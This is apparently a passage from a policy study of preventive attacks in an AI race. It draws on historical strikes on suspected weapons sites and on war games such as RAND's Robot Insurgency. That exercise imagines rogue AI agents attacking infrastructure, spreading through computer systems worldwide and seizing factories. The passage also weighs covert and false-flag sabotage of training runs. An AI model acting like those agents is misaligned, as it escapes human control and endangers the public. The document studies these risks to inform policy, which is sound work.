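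Resilience works well against reciprocal fear, as the backups in the worked game showed, but it is less certain to help against preventive attacks. A rival that fears future domination sees each new bunker as a sign that it is losing its chance to stop the leader. In the closing-window example, the government attacked at once because of the protected sites. The most dangerous time would be during construction, when the rival could see that the sites would soon be safe but could still destroy them.

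Frelinger and Mueller's second measure matters most for reducing the pressure to strike first. If both countries could counter whatever weapons the other's AI invented, coming second would be less frightening and both would have less reason to attack. The United States can develop such defences for itself, but China would still fear coming second, and might attack, unless it had them too. A policy that makes only one country resilient could provoke the response that Hendrycks and Khoja predict.

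Mazarr also proposes hiding parts of the AI industry. This is riskier than strengthening it because secrecy makes a rival more suspicious, as the models of secret arming show.

### Is a faster race safer?

In their chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether governments should want the dangerous period to end quickly. Kreps compares a long period of doubt about rivals' progress with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union did not yet understand each other's capabilities and limits. The two countries went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and several near misses.

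Besides recommending speed, Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs, even if the details of the models remain secret. She also expects that a government could use AGI to simulate how a rival would understand a blockade or new sanctions, and so avoid some of the misjudgements that turn crises into wars. Rivals that ran such simulations on similar assumptions might at least agree about the likely results of a move.

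Brundage argues that competition makes developers careless. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do so. Companies once held back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks for testing. Better procedures may explain some of this change, but Brundage thinks competition explains part of it. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

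Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of doubt. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's prediction. If that continues, the period of doubt will be short without anyone deliberately speeding up AI development, and hurrying would mainly leave less time for safety work and for checking a rival's intentions.

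Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Better information lets a government wait without simply trusting its rival, as long as the information arrives before the chance to act has passed. Faster progress leaves less time to get that information. If a model takes two months to develop instead of a year, a government has only two months to notice it, decide whether it is dangerous and talk to its owner.

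## Past strikes on suspected weapons sites

The closest precedents for attacks on AI projects are strikes on sites that governments suspected of making nuclear or chemical weapons. Those sites were usually easier to identify. A reactor needs special fuel and has a recognisable layout, whereas a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing. The attackers also ran smaller risks, because almost none of the states they struck had nuclear weapons. It is therefore only slightly reassuring that none of the strikes led to nuclear war. Governments made serious mistakes even under those conditions, and would probably make more when attacking AI projects.

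### A medicine factory in Sudan

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Two weeks earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. American officials believed that the factory was making an ingredient of the nerve gas VX with money from al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Their main evidence was a soil sample from near the plant, in which the CIA said it had found EMPTA, a chemical with no common use except in making VX.

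Some officials thought this was too little evidence to act on. The 9/11 Commission (2004) recounts that Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the White House, warned the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility". She also called the link to bin Laden uncertain. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently reached the same verdict as the White House staff, but both groups were probably relying on one report, so their agreement added almost no evidence.

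Berger told the Commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. Bombing a harmless factory by mistake looked far less serious than that, especially as Sudan could do little to retaliate.

Sudan let journalists into the ruins, and the factory's owner paid European laboratories to test samples from the site. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that none contained EMPTA or its breakdown product, which should last for years. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2% of it after five days. The CIA's sample was supposedly a month old when analysts tested it, so its positive result is hard to explain. The owner wanted the tests to clear the factory, but the United States could have settled the matter and chose not to. According to Human Rights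 Watch, it withheld its evidence, opposed a United Nations investigation and would not let an independent laboratory test the soil.

President Clinton and his advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought they had been right about Al-Shifa, but the Commission found no independent evidence to support them. The plant was probably an ordinary medicine factory, though years of argument have not settled the question.

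On the same day, the United States fired missiles at bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan that had to cross Pakistan. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons three months before, so Washington sent a senior general to assure Pakistan's army chief that the missiles were not coming from India. The precaution was sensible, but officials later wondered whether somebody in Pakistan had warned bin Laden, who escaped. A government planning to strike a data centre would face the same choice between keeping the attack secret and making sure that nobody blamed the wrong country.

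### Empty tunnels in North Korea

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. Such a facility would have broken a 1994 agreement in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme.

NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that satellite images showed tunnels and pipelines at the site, and that the military crew doing the digging had also built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. The amount of soil they had removed suggested that the site was big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied its cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* gives the volume as 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a reactor of about 200 megawatts. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea would soon make material for eight to ten bombs a year. Everybody inferred the site's purpose from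 its size, its builders and its water supply, much as an analyst today might infer a frontier training run from cooling towers and the name of the developer.

North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans look inside. It later accepted food instead. NTI puts the amount at 600,000 tons, worth about as much as the original demand. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted the food was purely humanitarian aid.

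Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean tunnels in May 1999 and spent two days inspecting them along routes they chose. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official statement, which describes mostly bare rock and no sign that equipment had ever been installed. The experts also concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later.

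The inspection resolved in days a question that years of satellite imagery had not, and it cost far less than a war. This was possible because the suspicion concerned one known place with a fixed layout. Inspectors who found a data hall empty could likewise rule out a training run there that month, but the owner could install chips and start one soon after they left.

The all-clear applied only to the tunnels, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, by Albright and Faragasso (2026), identifies a place about one kilometre from the tunnels where North Korea probably tested explosives for nuclear bombs. The site appears in satellite images from as early as 2010. The Americans had correctly suspected that North Korea was seeking nuclear weapons, but they were wrong about the tunnels, and bombing them in 1998 would not have destroyed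 a nuclear site.

### Iraq, from Osirak to 2003

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started working. The raid took less than two minutes and Israel lost no one. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Many politicians have since treated the raid as the model of a successful preventive attack. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

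Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, starting with what the reactor could have produced. Iraq wanted plutonium, and even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kg. Reiter collects estimates of the reactor's annual output, and the right-hand column below converts them into the time needed to produce 5 kg.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
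| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The governments' estimates differed by a factor of eight, even though they concerned a single reactor of known design that France had supplied and international inspectors could visit. A rival trying to predict what an unfinished AI model will be able to do has much less information.

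Reiter also thinks Iraq could not have used the reactor to make a bomb without being noticed. French technicians worked there all the time, and making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have responded by cutting off the fuel.

After the raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so that inspectors would confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

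Tamsett argues that the raid still worked because it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq had not solved the problems of bomb design by then either, so it would have had no weapon anyway. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and finds that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also started a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

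Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether Iraq had decided to build a weapon before Israel attacked. Reiter says that Saddam ordered one in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose honesty other insiders have challenged. Braut-Hegghammer's account, that Iraq had not yet decided, seems safer to rely on. If she is right, Israel's attack caused Iraq to start the kind of weapons programme it was meant to stop.

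When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, and missed.

The raid's effect on American intelligence lasted much longer. In November 1990 the agencies had found no organised Iraqi weapons programme and expected no bomb before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer. American aircraft had failed to bomb some of the nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the official American inquiry into what went wrong before the 2003 invasion, says that the discovery influenced the agencies' judgements for years afterwards.

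In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told the government that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. They also reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that nuclear weapons work had essentially ended in 1991. They found no mobile laboratories and no substantial chemical stockpile.

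The evidence that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons was mainly its order for high-strength aluminium tubes, which most US intelligence agencies thought were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said they were for rockets, but the analysts called this a cover story. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Short daily reports to the US president made the case look stronger than it was, because several reports could rely on the same source.

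The Commission thinks it was reasonable for analysts to suspect at first that Iraq might be hiding something. But they gradually shifted from looking for proof that Iraq had weapons to requiring proof that it had none, and they treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. A government that reasons this way about hidden training runs will not be reassured by an empty search, however good its spies are.

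Better spying might not have been enough either. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop the work and destroy the stocks, and the Commission accepts that doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked. A state that secretly abandoned a dangerous AI project could likewise be unable to prove that it had stopped.

These events are strong evidence that secret arming can lead to attacks on states that are not arming. A strike in 1981 drove a programme into hiding. Its discovery ten years later led the agencies to expect hidden programmes, and that expectation helped to cause a war over weapons that did not exist.

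### Israel's silence over al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, where Syria was constructing a reactor with North Korean help. This time the attacker had identified the site correctly. American officials later released photographs from inside the building, and international inspectors found traces of uranium there. The photographs mattered because Syria had disguised the outside, and only a source close to a project can provide that kind of evidence.

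Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, that destroying it would have been easy but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback". Israel then carried out the raid itself and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few foreign leaders complained.

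A common explanation for the silence is that Israel wanted to give Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a way to avoid retaliating. Silence let him pretend that little had happened, so he could hold back without looking weak. Syria did not retaliate, which fits this explanation, but it also had other reasons for restraint. Its army was much weaker than Israel's, and a loud complaint would have drawn attention to its undeclared reactor.

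It would be harder to stay silent after a missile strike on a large AI data centre, because its customers would lose service and anyone with a commercial satellite image could see the damage. Silence could work better after covert sabotage, which the owner can pass off as a technical fault, but the rival would then get no warning from it.

The raid seems to have ended Syria's reactor project, partly because Syria depended on foreign help and had a single main site, and later because the country fell into civil war. The record of attacks on nuclear facilities, on 16 occasions between 1942 and 2007, suggests that peacetime strikes caused modest delays and that wartime strikes were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where to aim. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a strike is most likely to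 discourage a state that has barely begun. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild, and may try harder than before. Strikes therefore work best early, when the evidence of a threat and the legal case for an attack are weakest.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran had learned from Iraq and Syria, and spread its nuclear programme over many sites. In *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argued that an attack was therefore unlikely to achieve much and less likely to happen than the press suggested. They added that Iran had enough experts to rebuild fairly quickly and might have secret sites that no attacker could target.

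Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and killed several nuclear scientists. On June 22 American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and then several at an American base in Qatar, before a ceasefire on June 24.

Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In an opinion article published a few days into the fighting, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) warned that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. The reaction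 he feared had a precedent in Iraq.

Whatever delay the earlier strikes caused, they did not end the conflict. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and Iran's retaliation reached data centres in the Gulf.

Like Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981, a leading AI developer depends on a few very large sites, which makes a first strike look attractive. But like Iran, and unlike Syria, it has thousands of skilled people who could start again, and it can keep copies of its models elsewhere. An attacker that expected one strike to be enough, as at al-Kibar, could have to strike repeatedly.

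### Why the United States did not bomb China

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. President Kennedy worried that China's fervent communist government would become more aggressive once it had the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using small nuclear weapons against the plants. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials (National Security Archive, 2001).

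The debate continued under President Johnson in 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports. American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help stop China, but it was not interested. The United States held back partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe.

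In 1964 the United States was watching China's nuclear programme closely and seriously considering an attack on it, but misjudged how much time it had. Less than two months before China tested its first bomb on October 16, American intelligence judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because China would not have enough fissile material. The analysts had spotted the test site, but they expected a plutonium bomb and underestimated China's progress with enriched uranium.

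Kennedy's fear about what China would do with the bomb also turned out to be exaggerated. China has never used it, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of the first Chinese test. A single case cannot show that waiting is always safe. But the officials who wanted to strike believed they were running out of time to act, and a nuclear-armed China proved much less dangerous than they had expected.

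### What makes a government attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of such decisions. It covers all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and tests which features of the two countries made this more likely. Sarah Kreps, the second author, also argues for a faster, more open AI race.

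Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the country developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that governments will accept serious consequences if they find the threat frightening enough.

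According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An effect that large relative to its error would rarely appear by chance. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not test whether choosing or coding the cases differently would change the result.

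The finding about retaliation is the most alarming for AI, but it also has the weakest support. Fuhrmann's case histories describe several governments that worried about the consequences, including the United States over China and North Korea, and India over Pakistan. The study also groups serious consideration of a strike with actual strikes. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop officials from drawing up plans, yet still stop a leader from ordering the attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, Osirak and al-Kibar, which is too few to test this properly.

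The study also leaves out countries that already had nuclear weapons, which matter most in the AI race. Fuhrmann's survey mentions a few relevant cases. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but they missed. These cases are weak evidence that nuclear weapons protect a country's most sensitive sites, because there are very few of them and nobody knows how close some came to an attack.

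None of the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons in Fuhrmann's survey hit a democracy. If the same pattern held for AI, an American attack on Chinese data centres would be more likely than the reverse. That would fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that the leading country is more likely to attack.

### India and Pakistan's promise

India came close to attacking Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike, which India abandoned at the last minute, and that her successor, Rajiv Gandhi, again considered one in 1986 and 1987. Pakistani officials thought about striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Fuhrmann believes that an attack on Kahuta could well have started a war.

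On December 31, 1988, Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Each country also promised not to help or encourage anyone else to do so, which mattered to Pakistan because India had hoped to carry out the Kahuta raid with Israel. The agreement covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every January 1 since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude. They kept doing so after fighting each other in 1999 and 2025.

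The agreement has no inspectors, and neither side has to prove that its list is complete. When they first exchanged lists, each reportedly suspected that the other had left out an enrichment plant. The agreement survived anyway, because it only requires each government not to attack the listed sites, whether or not it believes the other's list is complete.

An agreement of this kind could partly suit AI data centres. A government would reveal little by handing over a list of its largest sites, because their locations are already public. The government that received the list would find it harder to claim later that it had hit a civilian site by mistake. Such an agreement would also help make concrete Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

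India and Pakistan each disliked the other's nuclear programme but were prepared to live with it. A promise not to attack would be more difficult for a government that thinks a rival's training run could end in permanent domination, because it would have to spare the site it most wanted to destroy and accept a risk it is not prepared to live with.

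## What war games and experiments show about uncertain attacks

When a training run fails, its owner may not know whether a bug, a rival or someone else caused it. Most of the evidence about how a government would respond comes from war games, in which officials and analysts play out an invented crisis.

### A failure with several explanations

Suppose a developer is six weeks into a frontier training run when the model starts getting worse. The engineers go back to an earlier saved copy and try again, but the same thing happens. Faulty chips, damaged data or a mistake in the code could cause this. A rival's intelligence service could too, and it would try to make its work look like ordinary engineering trouble. Other possible culprits are a disgruntled employee, a criminal group, or a third country that would gain from a quarrel between the United States and China.

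Covert sabotage can look like an accident, so a government may mistake a real accident for sabotage. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) makes this mistake more likely, because a government whose rivals have threatened to sabotage its training runs will suspect them first when a run goes wrong.

The government would probably get its first account of a failed training run from the company. In RAND's exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. If sabotage were suspected, a chief executive might prefer to tell investors that foreign spies, rather than the company's own engineers, had ruined the run. Another might keep quiet about a real break-in to avoid admitting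 to poor security.

Tracing the interference to a particular computer or group would not establish who ordered it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that in cyber conflict, states can easily work through proxies and attackers have trouble signalling what they intend. So a government might identify the hackers correctly and still not know which state, if any, they worked for, or whether the aim was to delay one training run or to prepare for a war.

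### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begins with a large attack by an unknown party. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

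The 50 players took part in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks. The players discuss who did it and what to recommend. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, with unknown goals. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories.

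The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What the players wanted from China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | To deter or defeat it |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join the coalition |
| AI agents out of control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | To cooperate at once |

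The players thought these responses ruled each other out. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for help shutting down networks. In the scenario, a president who blamed China in the first week would have threatened an innocent country and lost the partner the United States needed most. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players leaned towards blaming China, but all four groups discussed the most likely culprit.

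The players' response to a suspected Chinese attack is worrying because they wanted to get ahead of China in the Taiwan Strait, one of the most likely places for a war between the United States and China. A saboteur who expected a limited dispute over a data centre could be badly wrong about where the victim would respond. If China were innocent, it would see American forces mobilising near Taiwan without knowing why, and would have to guess what they were about to do.

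The players also suggested steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. After a ruined training run, a developer could similarly disconnect the site from outside networks, test the chips and restart from a clean copy without accusing anyone. Military precautions are harder for a rival to interpret. If American commanders suddenly switched to backup communications, Chinese analysts might take it as preparation for an attack.

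In the second turn, the players wanted to strike back at the AI agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area. The agents had spread around the world, so some of the infected data centres would presumably be in other countries. A government there would see an American attack on its computers and have little means of checking the American explanation. All four groups wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

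The exercise is good evidence that experienced people find the question of blame hard to avoid, but much weaker evidence about what a president would do. The researchers took notes on the discussion and published its main themes without counting decisions, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. Everyone played an American official, so no Chinese team could react to American moves. The players also had to assume a world much like that of 2025, before Iran's retaliation reached data centres in the Gulf.

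### Doubt about the culprit and fear of the next attack

Players in other exercises did not retaliate quickly because they were unsure who had attacked. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes cyberattack scenarios involving China and Russia in which participants wanted to stop further attacks without starting a full-scale war. One said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Another said the government had to "hurry up and wait", taking forceful action while playing for time to find the culprit.

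That is fairly reassuring, given the obvious fear that a frightened government will lash out at its usual enemy. But the Robot Insurgency players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, and towards preventive action even if it was disruptive.

An example with invented numbers shows how these two kinds of doubt can work against each other. A government suspects a particular country of an attack and is considering retaliation. If the country is guilty, retaliating is worth 20, because it discourages future attacks. If the country is innocent, retaliating costs 80, because it starts a conflict with someone who had done nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the country is guilty. Retaliation is worthwhile when

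20 × *p* > 80 × (1 − *p*),

which means that the government has to be more than 80% sure.

Now suppose the government expects to lose 50 in another attack next week, and believes that retaliating against the guilty country would prevent it. Retaliating against the right country is then worth 70 instead of 20, and the government needs to be only 53% sure it has identified the right country. If it thinks there is an even chance of another attack, it needs to be 64% sure.

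A government that is 60% sure who attacked it would therefore wait if it thought the attacks were over, but would retaliate if it was certain that another was coming. It would know no more about the culprit in the second case, so retaliating would still carry a 40% chance of punishing the wrong country. The example assumes that retaliation works, and a government that doubted this would have more reason to wait.

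A developer that suspects sabotage of a training run can usually pause the run and investigate, which should make its government more patient. The government will be less patient if it believes a rival is about to overtake it, because each week of investigation will then feel like a loss.

### From cyberattack to military force

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cyber conflicts have grown within cyberspace but have not yet spread beyond it. If the pattern holds, a country that loses a training run to hackers will probably respond with a cyberattack.

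There are good reasons to doubt this would hold for a frontier training run. Governments have mostly been able to tolerate the damage from past cyberattacks, but MAIM concerns projects that one side may see as essential to its survival. The players in Robot Insurgency also considered military moves in response to a cyberattack, although that attack killed people and a ruined training run would probably kill nobody.

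The Tantalus war game tested whether threats of punishment can prevent cyberattacks. Its designers report in War on the Rocks that players were just as likely to be deterred from a cyber operation as from a conventional attack. But players who expected a cyber operation against their own side made such threats far less often. A government might therefore never threaten to retaliate for sabotage of its AI projects, even though the threat could perhaps prevent it.

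If Tantalus is right, the obvious advice is to announce the threat early, but this has a drawback when failures are hard to explain. A government that has publicly promised to punish sabotage will come under pressure to punish someone when an important training run fails, even if the cause was a bug. It could reduce that pressure by promising to respond only after a proper investigation, but a saboteur confident of leaving no evidence would then have less to fear.

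The reliability of such findings depends partly on how researchers collect them. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution runs crisis war games, some of which have included former foreign ministers and heads of state. She told The Record that each group first agrees on a plan and discusses its risks. The players then answer a survey about why they chose the plan, whether anyone dominated the discussion, and what they would have done with different capabilities. A group's plan may reflect one forceful person's opinion, and the survey can reveal disagreement that notes on the discussion may not record.

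### Does anyone need to know who the saboteur was?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the expectation of sabotage is enough to make a developer hesitate. This is a convincing account of what deters the developer. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of wrecking a project. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the project has about a 78% chance of being wrecked. That gives the developer a strong reason not to start, and knowing which rival was most likely to succeed would make little difference.

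The idea of using early sabotage as a warning works less well if the sabotage is anonymous. Even if a government realises that a training run was sabotaged, it can't tell whom to negotiate with or which part of its programme to stop unless it knows who objects and what would satisfy them.

A saboteur could get around this by admitting the act privately, but the victim would then know whom to punish. If the message were anonymous, a government whose training run had failed might not be able to tell whether it came from the saboteur or from someone taking credit for a bug.

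The more serious gap concerns how the victim responds. A doctrine of sabotage does not need retaliation to work, but a government that has lost a multibillion-dollar project may still retaliate. In Robot Insurgency, nearly everything the players wanted to do next depended on who they thought was responsible. A mistake about who was responsible could start a war between two countries even if neither had sabotaged the other.

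Anonymity also helps states that want an attack to be blamed on the wrong country. In principle, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, could sabotage an American training run and leave clues pointing to China. This would slow down the leading country and set Russia's two stronger competitors against each other. It would become easier as states get better at hiding their part in sabotage.

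The best defence of their position is that a victim who cannot identify the saboteur may do nothing, like the players who held back in the China and Russia scenarios, so anonymous sabotage might be safer than an open attack. This seems plausible for a single incident that causes a short delay, but less so after several, because the victim will expect more and may accept weaker evidence of who is responsible. A large missile strike is hard to disguise, so misattribution is mainly a danger at the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which governments may consider safe.

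### When players do not know how close a rival is

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which does not include an attack. American players learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

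The players had to judge whether either claim was true. They also disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring an advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, and one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who were more worried about AI's risks to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

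People with the same briefing recommended nearly opposite policies, depending on what they thought AGI would do. This weakly supports Burdette and Demelash's judgement that leaders who expect a decisive advantage are the most likely to attack. Predd and colleagues describe a link between players' beliefs and their recommendations, but some players may have been more hawkish from the start, which would explain both. An experiment could test whether the beliefs affect the recommendations by telling randomly chosen groups that AGI would, or would not, bring a lasting advantage. The exercise was also far from a direct test of MAIM's central case, because the players' options for countering China's progress did not have to include bombing.

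An older game, Intelligence Rising, did produce military attacks. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to build "radically transformative" AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The companies usually sided with their own governments. Espionage was widespread, and the theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

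That is close to what Hendrycks and his co-authors predict. However, teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left power divided among several winners. Good outcomes almost always required the competitors to coordinate, which was hard because players commonly deceived each other even after signing agreements to slow down. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. Such a guarantee would reduce the fear of domination that drives preventive attacks, if the weaker side believed it.

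Running Intelligence Rising made its facilitators considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Their findings are best read as the informed impressions of three people, collected through structured interviews, and the facilitators don't report in how many of the 43 games the losers attacked. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may encourage dramatic endings. A team that starts a war in the last round also doesn't have to play through the consequences.

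### How far to trust the players

League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, say that war games give players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action. People who have set aside an afternoon to manage a crisis want to do something, whereas a real government can often leave a problem alone for weeks. If this is right, the restraint of the players in the China and Russia scenarios deserves more weight than the attacks in Intelligence Rising, because those players held back in a setting that encouraged them to act.

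The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because players face no grieving families, angry voters or generals urgently pressing them for an answer. League and Dawson add that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, and that people's physical and mental state varies from day to day. Controlling for all of this would take more games than even a well-funded team could run with human players.

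These exercises involve too few groups to give reliable probabilities. Suppose all four Robot Insurgency groups had voted to retaliate against China. If similar groups did so only half the time, all four would still vote that way about 6% of the time, so the result would not rule out a true rate of one in two. It would be even weaker evidence of how a president with real intelligence reports and different advisers would act.

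RAND has run many more of these exercises. In its October 2025 newsletter, Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven presents them as practice for a crisis rather than a forecast of one. They have helped players identify things a government could prepare now, such as a channel to Beijing and a team able to investigate an AI-run attack quickly.

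More runs of the game would help estimate how players behave only if researchers kept the scenario the same and recorded decisions consistently. Smith and colleagues suggest a particularly useful variation in which players can quickly analyse the attack and identify the attacker. Comparing these groups with groups left in doubt could show whether faster attribution prevents mistaken retaliation or mainly makes governments retaliate sooner.

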